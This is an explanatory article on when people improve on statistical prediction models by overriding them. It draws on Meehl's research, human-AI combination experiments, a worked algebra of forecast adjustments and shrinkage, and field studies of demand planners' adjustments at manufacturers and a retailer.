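# When People Improve on a Prediction Algorithm by Overriding It

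## What an override is, and why models usually predict better than people

Many organisations use statistical models to predict things they have to act on, such as how much of a product will sell next week, whether a borrower will repay, or which patients are likely to return to hospital. Often a member of staff sees the model's output and can change it. An override is any human decision to change or reject a model's output before anyone acts on it. Psychologists have argued about overrides since the 1950s. On average, people who can overrule a decent model tend to add little accuracy or lose some. But that average covers very different cases, and in some of them the person predicts better than the model for reasons we can identify in advance.

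Suppose a bakery plans its Saturday baking with a sales model. From past Saturdays, the season and the weather, the model predicts what will happen: the bakery will sell 120 loaves. How many loaves to bake is a decision, which depends on both the prediction and the cost of baking too many or too few. Suppose the manager knows that a street market will open outside the shop that morning for the first time, and raises the forecast to 160. This is an adjustment, an override that changes a numerical forecast. Even a manager who is right about the market can raise the forecast so far that it ends up further from actual sales than the model's figure was. The manager could also have left the forecast at 120 and baked 140 loaves, because an empty shelf at noon costs the bakery more than a few stale loaves. If the system had recommended baking 120, that would also be an override, but the manager would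 not be disagreeing about what will probably happen. Other overrides don't involve a number, as when a judge releases a defendant whom a risk tool labels dangerous.

### The record against human judgment

The presumption against overriding goes back to the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* compared two ways of turning facts about a person into a prediction. In the clinical method, a professional thinks the facts over. In the statistical method, a formula or table combines them. Meehl found about 20 studies that had tried both. Looking back four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reported that the statistical method had equalled or beaten the professionals in every one. (Meehl had originally scored one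 study for the clinicians, but its statistics turned out to be inflated.)

The formulas in these early studies were often crude. One from 1928 predicted how 3,000 Illinois prisoners would do on parole by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each had. Three prison psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure, and they left a sizeable fraction of cases undecided. A 1943 study of first-year college grades is closer to the question of overrides, because the counsellors had more information to go on. The formula used only an aptitude score and the student's high school record. The counsellors also had further tests, an eight-page form the student had filled out and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

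The larger body of evidence came from a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. It covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour, with 617 comparisons of professionals and formulas. Grove and Meehl counted a study as a win only if the gap was at least as large as that between hit rates of 50% and 60%. By that standard, the formula won 64 studies, the professionals won 8, and 64 were roughly ties. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full account published by Grove, Zald and colleagues in 2000, reported an average advantage of about 10% for the formulas. Depending on the analysis, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies.

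This margin is modest, and many of the studies were ties. But in most of the studies the professionals had all the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. A tie in those studies means that the extra information did not make the professionals more accurate than the formula. A formula also usually costs less to run. Grove and Meehl found nothing obvious that the eight exceptions had in common, and the professionals' experience made little or no difference.

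Models usually predict better than people largely because they are consistent. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, and people do not. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg studied 29 clinicians who had judged from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He fitted an equation to each clinician's ratings to imitate that clinician's judgment, then checked both against the patients' actual diagnoses. All 29 equations were more accurate than the clinicians they imitated. Each equation used the clinician's imperfect weighting of the facts, but applied it the same way every time. The effect is small, but by 1981 researchers had reproduced it in 15 studies.

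People also give facts the wrong weights, which a model fitted to past outcomes can largely avoid, and they try to foresee too much. A formula for college grades already reflects, on average, the illnesses and family troubles that nobody can predict for a given student, because these affected past students too. A counsellor who builds a story about one student has to guess at such events. Practice does not obviously fix these problems. In another of Goldberg's studies, judges who learned the right answer after each of 861 trials still did not come close to the accuracy of an equation that gave four variables equal weight.

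### Broken legs

Meehl also gave the best-known argument for overriding. A sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night, and for a certain professor it gives a probability of 0.84 for Friday. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast, so nobody would still accept the 0.84. After this example, psychologists call a case a broken-leg case when a single rare, decisive fact outside the model makes its prediction plainly wrong. Model builders have good reason to leave such facts out, since each is too rare to be worth including and the number of combinations grows quickly (ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024). Still, many such facts, each rare, can together affect a sizeable share of cases.

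Meehl worried that people would treat too many cases as broken-leg cases. In the cinema example, it is nearly certain that the leg is in a cast and that someone in a hip cast does not go out. A parole board member who thinks a prisoner's new marriage will keep him out of trouble cannot be that certain, because the marriage may be less happy than it looks and its effect on reoffending is a guess.

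Grove and Meehl support the warning with simple counting. Suppose a professional and a model each make yes-or-no predictions about the same 100 cases and agree on 80 of them. Their scores on those 80 are identical, and on each of the other 20 exactly one of them is right. If the professional were right on more than half of those 20, the professional would have the better total. Since the studies show professionals doing no better in total, they cannot be right in most of the disagreements overall.

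Grove and Meehl go on to say that overrides based on a real broken leg may still succeed. Many disagreements may come only from the professional weighing ordinary facts badly or inconsistently. Suppose 4 of the 20 disagreements rest on apparent broken legs, and the professional is right in 3 of those but in only 6 of the other 16. The professional then gets 69 cases right against the model's 71, and looks like someone who should never override. Yet following the model everywhere except in those 4 cases would get 73 right. If the professional gave up only the broken-leg overrides, the score would fall to 67.

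So useful overrides may exist without showing up in the totals. Grove and Meehl advised accepting that the equation is better in general and setting a high threshold for departing from it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether people could do this.

### When people see the model's prediction first

The older studies compared a person's prediction with a model's, whether or not the person had seen the model's prediction. Newer experiments more closely resemble overriding at work. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how people performed alone, how an AI system performed alone, and how the two performed together. In more than 95% of the combinations, the person received the system's output and then made the final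 decision.

The answer depends heavily on what the combination of person and algorithm is compared with. The combinations did clearly better than people working alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two, person or algorithm, was better alone (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). Hedges' g is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores; by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The comparison with people alone matters to a hospital that must keep a doctor in charge, while the comparison with the better of the two is the relevant one for an organisation choosing whether to allow overrides at all.

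Combining people with an AI did beat either one alone when the people were better than the AI on their own (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made results worse than leaving the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73%, on different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, and people with the AI scored 69%, 4 points below the AI alone. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, and people with the AI scored 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves over the AI. That seems plausible, but their analysis did not test it.

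If this condition is right, it counts against overriding in the settings where organisations most often use prediction models, because the model usually predicts better overall there. But the condition concerns average ability on a whole task. Someone who is worse than the model across all Saturdays may still be better on the Saturday of the street market, and experiments in which participants see little beyond the review or picture are poorly suited to detecting this. The results also varied enormously between experiments.

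For an update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and pool experiments with generative AI, meaning systems that produce text or images. As of October 2026 they had 1,955 results from 420 papers. Combinations of a person and an AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35), though only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. The analysis excludes simple predictive models, so it is only indirect evidence about sales forecasts and risk scores. It does make weak or outdated AI a less likely explanation for the 2024 result. Combinations did better where the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, but other features of those studies could explain this, so Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as an idea to test in further experiments.

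### Four ways a model can be faulty in a given case

When a person has good grounds to override a generally accurate model, the model's output usually has a fault in that case. Identifying the fault helps because different faults require different knowledge.

The model may lack a fact, like the broken leg or the street market. Or it may have a wrong input because someone typed last Saturday's sales as 12 instead of 120, or because a data feed broke, as happened with a risk tool that child-abuse hotline workers used. To spot a wrong input, a person only has to notice that the output does not fit the facts on file, which takes no rare knowledge or foresight.

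A case may also be unlike the model's training data. For example, the bakery might open an airport branch where Saturdays look nothing like those at the old shop. Critics of formulas have long made this point. Grove and Meehl think the critics exaggerate it, because even roughly weighted formulas hold up well in new places, but they accept that a major change, such as a new probation law, calls for a fresh check. Overriding the model in an unusual case is still difficult, because human experience comes from the same past as the training data. Knowing that a case is unusual is a reason to doubt the model, but that alone doesn't show whether to raise or lower the prediction.

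Finally, the model's objective may leave out something that matters. A sales forecast can be perfectly accurate and still be a poor guide to how much to bake, because it doesn't include the cost of an empty shelf. Vaccaro and colleagues raise the same issue for radiology and bail, where a rare error can do extreme harm. A person who prevents a few of those errors may be worth keeping even if the AI is more accurate on average, but would count as a loss in an experiment that scores only accuracy.

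Developers can fix some of these faults permanently. If a fact that staff keep bringing up predicts the outcome, a statistician can add it to the equation so that every later prediction uses it. The case for overriding is strongest when the fact is too rare to be worth modelling or reaches staff too late for anyone to add it.

### Too little trust and too much

People make two opposite mistakes with models. Algorithm aversion means relying on a model less than its accuracy warrants, often after seeing it err. A bakery manager does this when she cuts this week's forecast only because last week's was off. Automation bias means following a model's output despite available evidence that it is wrong, as when she bakes the 120 loaves the model forecast even though she can see stallholders setting up outside. The same manager can make both mistakes in one month, so the number of overrides alone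 is a poor guide to whether someone trusts the model too much or too little.

Neither error is universal. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021) had 1,500 people estimate the size of crowds in photographs. Each participant guessed, saw advice attributed either to an algorithm or to the average of 5,000 other people, and guessed again. Overall, participants moved further towards the advice attributed to the algorithm, especially when the photograph was hard. But they also discounted bad advice more when it was attributed to the algorithm. When the advice was double the true number, the weight they gave it dropped by about 11 percentage points if it was attributed to other people, and by more than 14 if it was attributed to the algorithm.

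Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) found a stranger form of aversion in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, an experiment on lie detection. They showed 373 people written accounts of things like car accidents and hospital stays, together with the verdicts of a fictitious AI classifier that was right either 54% or 89% of the time. Participants followed the more accurate classifier more closely, but they departed more from verdicts that were more confident, above all when the classifier called the writer a liar. Their changes either made the classifier's judgments worse or had no effect, partly because participants overrated their own ability to spot lies, a task at which untrained people do no better than chance. Loconte and colleagues also point to the social consequences of accusing someone of lying. To the extent that participants were trying to avoid these,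 they were weighing something that the accuracy score leaves out, and not all of their departures were mistakes about who was lying.

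## How much a person must know for an adjustment to reduce error

Whether the bakery manager's raised forecast is better than the model's depends on how much the street market adds to sales and how well she judges that amount. Yaniv and Hogarth proposed in *Judgmental versus statistical prediction* (1993) that whether people or models predict better depends on how much contextual information there is and who has it. A newer, simpler model can be used to calculate how much a person must know for an adjustment to reduce error.

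### Public features, private features and noise

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, divide the influences on an outcome into three parts. Public features, such as the season, are available to both the person and the algorithm. Private features are known facts too, but only the person has them. Noise is whatever nobody can foresee. The algorithm uses only the public features, so even a perfectly fitted one leaves something out. In their online experiments, people forecast product demand with an algorithm's predictions in view. An invented equation for demand shows how the three parts combine:

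demand = 131 + 1.6 × (public feature) + 0.75 × (private feature) + noise

Suppose the public feature is 20 and the private feature averages zero across products. The algorithm forecasts 131 + 32 = 163. If the private feature for this product is 80, the best possible forecast is 223. The gap of 60 is the missing effect, v. Actual demand may still differ from 223 because of noise, which no forecaster can predict.

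The effect missing from the forecast can be smaller than the full effect of what the person knows. Say the bakery sells 30 more loaves when the local football team plays at home, and most home games fall in winter. The model has no fixture list, but it uses the season, so its winter forecasts already include the average boost from home games. A manager who adds all 30 loaves counts part of the boost twice. This is an example of correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping pieces of evidence as if they were independent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) studies it, among other subjects, with a model of a person who may combine private information imperfectly with an AI's recommendation.

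### The rule for one case

Call the person's adjustment a. Before the adjustment, the forecast is v away from the best possible forecast. Afterwards it is v − a away. The reduction in squared error is therefore

v² − (v − a)² = a(2v − a).

Noise adds the same amount to the expected squared error of both forecasts, so it does not affect the reduction in error. The reduction is positive only if a has the same sign as v and is less than twice the size of v.

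In the bakery, the manager raised the forecast from 120 to 160, so a is 40. If the best possible forecast was 150, then v is 30 and the adjustment reduces squared error by 40 × (60 − 40) = 800. She overshot by 10 loaves but still did better than the model. If the market added only 15 loaves to expected sales, the same adjustment increases squared error by 400, even though she was right that sales would be higher.

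An adjustment can be well off in size and still remove most of the avoidable error. The best adjustment is v, which reduces squared error by v², but an adjustment of half or one and a half times v still achieves three quarters of that reduction. Getting the direction wrong does much more harm, because an adjustment of the right size with the wrong sign doubles the distance from the best forecast and so quadruples the avoidable squared error. Adjusting too little is also safer than adjusting too much, since even a very small adjustment in the right direction reduces error, while one that is too large does not.

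Squared error gives large misses extra weight, which suits many businesses but not all. If noise is equally likely to push the outcome up or down, using absolute error (the distance between forecast and outcome) instead changes only the size of the gain, not the limits on a useful adjustment.

### The rule for many cases

Nobody knows v exactly when making an adjustment. The more useful question is whether someone who adjusts many forecasts reduces error on average.

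Suppose v averages zero across cases and has variance V, the average of its square. The person's adjustments follow v, but imperfectly. They are too high by a constant amount b, the bias, and they also vary at random around that level with variance s², because the person reads similar situations differently on different days. So a = v + b + n, where n is the random part and is unrelated to v. After the adjustment, the forecast is no longer v away from the best possible one. It is b + n away. The average reduction in squared error is

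V − b² − s².

An adjustment replaces the model's avoidable error, V, with the person's own error, b² + s², so it reduces error only when b² + s² is less than V. An expert with real knowledge can therefore make forecasts worse, even if they pick up all of the missing effect, as this formula assumes.

If a forecaster's adjustments are 5 units too high on average and vary randomly with a standard deviation of 10, these mistakes always add 25 + 100 = 125 to the mean squared error. V, however, can differ between two kinds of week in the demand equation. In quiet weeks, the private feature is a whole number between −10 and 10, each equally likely. Multiplying it by 0.75 gives a missing effect of at most 7.5 units in either direction, so V is about 20.6. In event weeks, the private feature has a size between 50 and 150 and is equally likely to be positive or negative, so V is about 6,100.

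The forecaster has complete information about the private feature and is equally skilled in quiet weeks and event weeks. The adjustments increase squared error by about 104 in quiet weeks and reduce it by nearly 6,000 in event weeks. In unsquared terms, the model's typical avoidable error is 4.5 units in quiet weeks and 78 in event weeks, while the forecaster's is about 11 in both.

An organisation that looks only at the overall average can easily miss this. The table shows the average reduction in squared error per week for different shares of event weeks, first for a forecaster who adjusts every week and then for one who adjusts only in event weeks.

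| Share of event weeks | Adjusting every week | Adjusting only in event weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −44 | 60 |
| 2% | 17 | 120 |
| 10% | 504 | 598 |
| 50% | 2,937 | 2,989 |

When 2% of weeks are event weeks, the average is positive and management would probably conclude that the overrides work, even though they do harm on average in the other 98%. Leaving those other weeks alone would make the gain about seven times as large. When 1% are event weeks, the average is negative, and management might ban overrides and lose the useful ones. When half are event weeks, the harm in quiet weeks makes almost no difference to the average, so nobody has much reason to look for it.

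The assumption that random error stays the same size in all cases simplifies the calculation but is probably wrong. People may well be less precise about big, unusual events. But the conclusion holds even if they are considerably less precise. If the random error in event weeks had a standard deviation of half the missing effect, the average reduction would still be about 4,550. Adjusting for large effects stops reducing error only when the person's error about the effect is roughly as big as the effect.

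The person doesn't need complete information either. If they know only part of the missing effect, V in the formula shrinks to the variance of the known part. For example, someone might know only whether the private feature is positive or negative in an event week, and always adjust by the average amount, 75 units up or down. Before subtracting bias and noise, the benefit is 5,625, or 92% of the benefit of complete information. When effects are large, knowing the direction and roughly the usual size provides most of the benefit.

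### Why small adjustments rarely pay

A perfect adjustment of 3 loaves reduces squared error by 9, while one of 40 loaves reduces it by 1,600, as much as about 178 of the smaller ones. So small adjustments help little even when people get them right, and checking and changing a forecast takes staff time.

People usually don't get them exactly right. The forecaster in the example would need to become far more precise before adjusting reduced error in quiet weeks. Removing only the bias or only the random variation would not be enough. Without the random variation, the bias would still add 25 to the mean squared error, which is more than V (20.6). Without the bias, the standard deviation of the random variation would still have to fall from 10 to below 4.5.

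The size of an adjustment is also some evidence of the reason for it. In quiet weeks, this forecaster's adjustments mostly fall between −20 and 30, so an adjustment of 70 almost certainly means an event week. Company data fit this pattern. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) found that larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often damaged it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* suggests that staff make large changes only for very good reasons because making them takes courage.

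Some small adjustments do reduce error. If a café cancels its standing order for 5 loaves, the manager knows the missing effect almost exactly, and lowering the forecast by 5 is right. Whether an adjustment helps depends on how large the effect is compared with the person's uncertainty about it, and most small adjustments come from vague impressions rather than cancelled orders. Large adjustments can also be wrong, and someone who changes forecasts by 70 units in response to every rumour will do much more damage than someone who tweaks them by 3.

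### Shrinking adjustments

An organisation can sometimes rescue harmful adjustments by using only part of each one. Suppose it multiplies every adjustment by a number k. Writing E[ ] for the average over cases, the average reduction in squared error becomes

2k E[av] − k² E[a²],

which is largest when

k = E[av] / E[a²].

The top of this fraction measures how closely the adjustments follow the missing effect. The bottom measures how large the adjustments are, including their errors. For the forecaster in the example, the best multiplier is V / (V + 125). In event weeks it is 0.98, so the organisation should use the adjustments almost unchanged. In quiet weeks it is 0.14, and using 14% of each adjustment turns an average loss of 104 into a gain of only about 3.

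A single multiplier for all weeks would not achieve this. If half the weeks are event weeks, the best common multiplier is 0.96, because event weeks account for most of both averages. With that multiplier, the forecaster's adjustments would still increase squared error by about 95 in quiet weeks. The organisation needs separate multipliers for different kinds of cases, or a rule that ignores small adjustments and accepts large ones.

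An organisation can estimate the multiplier from its records, even though it can never observe the missing effect directly. Since noise is unrelated to the adjustments, it can use the model's actual past errors in place of v in the formula, provided it saved the model's original forecasts as well as the adjusted ones. The same records can reveal bias. If the model is right on average, adjustments should average zero, so a planner whose adjustments average +5 is probably too optimistic by about 5 units. It makes sense to subtract this bias before shrinking what remains of each adjustment.

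Shrinking works for probabilities too. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) describes a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and a forecaster states the probability of two heads. With no information, the right answer is 0.25. The researcher then reports two tosses to the forecaster, but only one of them belongs to the game. The forecaster does not realise this, so answers 1 after hearing of two heads and 0 otherwise. The useful information in these answers reduces squared error by 0.0625, but the noise adds 0.125, so the error rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. The forecaster would have done better to ignore the report and answer 0.25, even though the report contained true information about the game.

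The best multiplier is the information divided by the sum of the information and the noise, which here is one third. After a report of two heads, the forecaster should move a third of the way from 0.25 to 1, which gives 0.5. This is the right probability because one toss is known to be heads and the other is still unknown. A forecaster who understood how much noise the reports contained would make this correction unprompted, but Satopää and colleagues assume that real forecasters do not know about their own noise and bias.

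They applied the same division to a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, with thousands of participants. Training in probability, working in teams and putting the best forecasters together each improved accuracy, mostly by reducing noise, even though the training was partly meant to reduce bias. The participants were not adjusting a model's forecasts, so the evidence about overrides is indirect, but it suggests that organisations might improve forecasts more by making their staff consistent than by giving them more information.

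Choosing the multiplier is harder for someone with no track record. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who must decide how much weight to give an AI prediction of unknown quality. The same algebra applies when the model's forecast is the starting point and the person's opinion is the uncertain addition. The organisation subtracts from the person's forecast the part that the model's forecast already predicts, then adds a fraction of the remainder to the model's forecast. If it knows how the remainder relates to the outcome, it can choose a fraction that reduces error, unless the two are completely unrelated.

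Byun and Wilder show that even without that knowledge, a small fraction is guaranteed to help under two conditions. The organisation must be confident that the person's forecast has at least a minimum positive relationship with the outcome, and the person's errors must not be positively correlated with the model's. A small fraction is safe for the same reason as an adjustment that is smaller than ideal. It may capture only part of the benefit, but it doesn't overshoot.

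The condition on errors is hard to meet. If the person and the model tend to be wrong in the same direction, an adjustment can be guaranteed to reduce error only when the shared error is small enough, and that limit gets tighter as the starting forecast gets more accurate. Byun and Wilder found positively correlated errors when they compared people with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, on forecasting and social science questions. Sales models differ from language models, but a planner and a model that have both learned from the same five years of sales may well share many errors. The planner's opinion is most useful when it draws on another source, such as a phone call with a customer.

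### When the model is wrong by the same amount every time

So far the missing effect has averaged zero. Now suppose the bakery starts staying open two hours later on Saturdays, and the model's forecasts are 20 loaves too low every week. A manager who notices this, with the same bias of 5 and random variation of 10 as before, reduces squared error by 400 − 125 = 275 a week. Adding 20 to every forecast would reduce it by 400, without requiring her judgment each week.

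Adding a fixed correction like this is a form of recalibration, a systematic adjustment of a model's outputs so that they match outcomes on average. Recalibration can also correct a model that is always 10% too low. Once someone has made the correction, the manager should stop adding about 20 loaves herself, because that would count the longer hours twice. Her adjustments are then useful only to the extent that she knows something that varies from one Saturday to the next.

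Overrides can therefore improve accuracy on average even if staff have no private information about individual cases. Staff may only be correcting a constant error in the model, by hand and rather noisily. To test this, an organisation can recalibrate the model on past data and check whether the adjustments would still have helped.

Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, reach a similar conclusion about where to use expensive human judgment. In their analysis, a human assessment is more valuable the more it varies in ways the AI's assessment does not explain, and the better that variation predicts the outcome. The size of the gap between the two assessments does not matter in itself. If an AI scores every paper two points too high but ranks the papers as a human would, a human assessment adds almost nothing.

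Tan and colleagues tested this on up to 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, predicting the average score that reviewers gave each paper. Language models rated ten aspects of each paper, such as originality and clarity, and a selection rule chose three aspects for which to add human assessments. The average error with those three was within 0.013 points of the average error with human assessments of all ten. Choosing aspects by how much the human and the AI disagreed worked substantially worse. The absolute accuracy is probably overstated, because a language model extracted the human assessments from existing reviews and reviewers weren't asked for them directly. The poor result for disagreement is more relevant to overrides, since a large gap between a person's assessment and a model's tends to attract attention.

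People can still have an advantage for a while after a constant error appears. If Saturday sales typically vary by 20 loaves around a correct forecast, the average error over four Saturdays is uncertain by about 10 loaves, and it takes 16 Saturdays to bring that down to 5. The manager knew about the longer opening hours before the first of those Saturdays. She can reasonably adjust the forecast by hand until there is enough data to recalibrate the model, provided she tells whoever maintains it why.

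## Demand planners and events the sales model has not seen

The largest body of field evidence on adjustments comes from companies that forecast sales. A food manufacturer may forecast a few hundred products every month, and a large retailer many thousands every week. These companies employ demand planners, who check the model's forecasts and change those that look wrong. Many of the companies store the model's forecast, the planner's forecast and the actual sales, so researchers can measure how each adjustment affected accuracy.

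### How a company forecast is made

The process usually starts with a simple statistical method that uses only a product's past sales. A common one is exponential smoothing, which moves the forecast part of the way towards the latest sales figure. Suppose the bakery's model forecast 120 loaves, the shop sold 160, and the method moves the forecast a fifth of the way. The next forecast is 120 + 0.2 × 40 = 128. This works well for gradual change, but the method has no data showing that the 160 came from a half-price offer, or that another offer starts next month. The offer also makes later forecasts too high. If sales go straight back to 120, the model still forecasts 128 for the first ordinary week and about 126 for the second.

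Planners then go through the forecasts, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. They may know that a promotion or a price change is coming, that a large customer has switched to another supplier, or that a competitor is about to launch a rival product. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues observed this process at four companies based in Britain for *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006). Promotions were the most important reason for adjusting forecasts at all but one, a drug company. Planners also mentioned price changes, the weather and stock levels.

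Forecasters commonly adjust statistical forecasts. For *Against Your Better Judgment?* (2007), Fildes and Goodwin surveyed 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States, and found that only a quarter of their forecasts came from a statistical method alone.

Companies often judge planners by forecast value added, the change in accuracy or bias between the model's forecast and the forecast after human adjustment. If the model's error was 30% and the planner's was 22%, the planner added 8 points of accuracy. A negative figure means the adjustment made the forecast worse.

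### What adjustments did at four companies

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, analysed more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Three were manufacturers, of medicines, food and household cleaning products, and the fourth was a national retailer. Adjustments improved average accuracy at the three manufacturers but not at the retailer.

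*Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, a 2007 article by Fildes and Goodwin on the same companies, reports that planners adjusted 75% of forecasts. That figure describes the manufacturers better than the data as a whole. Planners at the food company changed 91% of their forecasts, while the retailer's four forecasters, who had over 26,000 to make each week, changed only about 8%. Most of the data came from the retailer, so planners adjusted just 19% of all the forecasts.

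At the manufacturers, adjustments cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. The percentage error is the gap between the forecast and sales as a share of sales, so a forecast of 120 is 20% off if the company sells 100. The overall gain was modest, but the results differed greatly between raised and lowered forecasts, which the 2006 working paper covers in detail.

| Forecasts | Mean error, model | Mean error, adjusted | Median error, model | Median error, adjusted |
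|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |
| Retailer, raised | 32.1% | 64.9% | 21.2% | 43.2% |
| Retailer, lowered | 40.9% | 28.5% | 25.0% | 20.9% |

The manufacturers' planners raised 4,013 forecasts, which increased their mean error by 10.5 points, and lowered 3,392, which reduced their mean error by 20.3 points. Averaging over all 7,405 gives the 3.6-point gain. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the gain would have been over 20 points if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments. That figure seems to be the average over the lowered forecasts alone. If the average also included the raised forecasts, reset to the model's figures, the gain would be about 9 points.

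A ban would also have prevented some good adjustments. The mean error of the manufacturers' raised forecasts rose but the median error fell, so a small number of very bad adjustments caused most of the added error. At the retailer, both the mean and the median error doubled, which suggests that bad adjustments were more widespread there.

Larger adjustments were more often in the right direction. When the manufacturers' planners raised a forecast by more than the median percentage, sales came in above the model's forecast 74% of the time, compared with 55% for smaller increases. Sales came in below the model's forecast after 79% of the larger reductions and 63% of the smaller ones. One reason is that an event that adds 60% to sales is easier to distinguish from ordinary monthly variation than one that adds 3%.

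Blocking small adjustments can make forecasts less accurate. When Fildes and colleagues cancelled the smaller half of the adjustments in a later part of the data, the manufacturers' mean errors went up. Many of the small reductions had been cautious but in the right direction. The clearest drawback of small adjustments may be the time they take. The drug company held 17 forecast review meetings a month, which used about 80 hours of managers' time.

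A wrong-sided adjustment moves the forecast away from the outcome, as when a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward adjustments and 28% of downward ones were wrong-sided. At the retailer, half of the upward adjustments were wrong-sided, so its planners did no better than chance when they raised a forecast.

Some wrong-sided adjustments are only bad luck. Suppose a planner knows that an event adds 10 units to expected sales, and that sales vary around their expected level with a standard deviation of 20. If that variation follows a bell curve, sales will still fall below the model's forecast about 31% of the time, making even a perfect adjustment wrong-sided. Fildes and Goodwin estimate that removing half of the manufacturers' wrong-sided upward adjustments would have improved accuracy by 7 points. Better information would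 probably have achieved less, because planners could not have known in advance which adjustments would be wrong by chance.

### How the error measure can reverse the verdict

Percentage errors make downward adjustments look better than they are. Suppose sales will be either 50 or 150 units, with equal probability, and the model forecasts 100. Its error will be either 100% or 33%, an average of 67%. A planner who knows nothing more lowers the forecast to 50. The error will now be either zero or 67%, an average of 33%, so the planner seems to have halved it. But the average error in units is 50 both before and after the adjustment, and the mean squared error has doubled from 2,500 to 5,000.

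A forecast that is too low can be at most 100% off, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage. This probably explains some of the contrast between raised and lowered forecasts at the four companies. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the median errors, which depend much less on extreme cases, also fell more for lowered forecasts than for raised ones.

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, found that whether adjustments appear to improve forecasts can depend on how accuracy is measured. The adjustments they studied reduced accuracy on some traditional measures but improved it on average on the measure they recommend.

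For each product, their measure divides the planner's average miss in units by the model's. It then combines these ratios using a geometric mean, giving more weight to products with more forecasts. If a planner doubles the average miss for one product (a ratio of 2) and halves it for another (a ratio of 0.5), the ordinary average of the ratios is 1.25, which makes the planner look worse than the model. The geometric mean is the square root of 2 × 0.5, which is 1, so the gain and the loss cancel out.

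This gives equal weight to forecasts that are too high and too low, which a company needs to know who predicts demand better. It does not measure what the errors cost, so *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, a field experiment at a chain of spare-parts stores, evaluated adjustments by profit.

### Are planners too optimistic?

Fildes and Goodwin attribute the poor record of upward adjustments mainly to optimism, which enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing may encourage. The manufacturers' errors fit this explanation well. Where planners raised a forecast, the model's figure was typically about 10% below actual sales, so on the whole they had picked the right products. But they raised the forecasts roughly twice as much as they should have. The adjusted forecast was typically about 9% above sales, so the error was almost as large as before, in the opposite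 direction. The size of the overshoot is partly predictable, and *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts* (Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas, 2010) showed that a company can therefore correct for it statistically.

Fildes and colleagues also tested whether planners had only got the timing wrong, for instance by expecting an increase in March when it came in April. If so, adjustments made just after a wrong-sided one should rarely have been wrong-sided. But 43% of the upward adjustments that followed a wrong-sided one were also wrong-sided, which is above the usual rate.

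Optimism explains the lowered forecasts less well than the raised ones. If planners were optimistic, they would cut forecasts by too little, and most lowered forecasts would end up above sales. At the manufacturers, only 46% did, compared with 66% of raised forecasts. Either planners are optimistic only about good news, or something else makes them raise forecasts too far.

One possibility is that planners worry about running out of stock. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) reports that 64% of forecasters in Fildes and Goodwin's research thought forecasting too low was the more expensive mistake. A planner who prefers to forecast too high may still have a realistic view of what will sell.

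At the retailer, this seems to have been a large part of the problem. Upward adjustments there increased the average error from 32% to 65%, and the planners were often estimating how much stock to hold rather than how much would sell. If the system forecast sales of 500 units, they might enter 550 so that the shops would rarely run out. This may be a sensible stock decision, but it counts as a bad forecast. About 83% of the raised forecasts exceeded sales, which is about what you would expect if planners deliberately aimed to have enough stock in five weeks out of six.

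This only partly excuses the planners. They called their adjusted figures forecasts, so colleagues could easily mistake them for expected sales and add a second safety margin. The company had never decided how often it was willing to run out of stock, or checked whether the adjustments left it with too much. When planners lowered forecasts, the results were close to unbiased, which would be unexpected if they were always adding a margin.

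Experiments suggest that forecasters confuse demand with stock needs. In *A hidden anchor* (2023), Fahimnia, Arvan and colleagues found that a company's service level, its target for how often it should have enough stock, influenced people's forecasts of demand. This happened even though the experimenters clearly told participants to forecast the most likely demand and paid them for accuracy.

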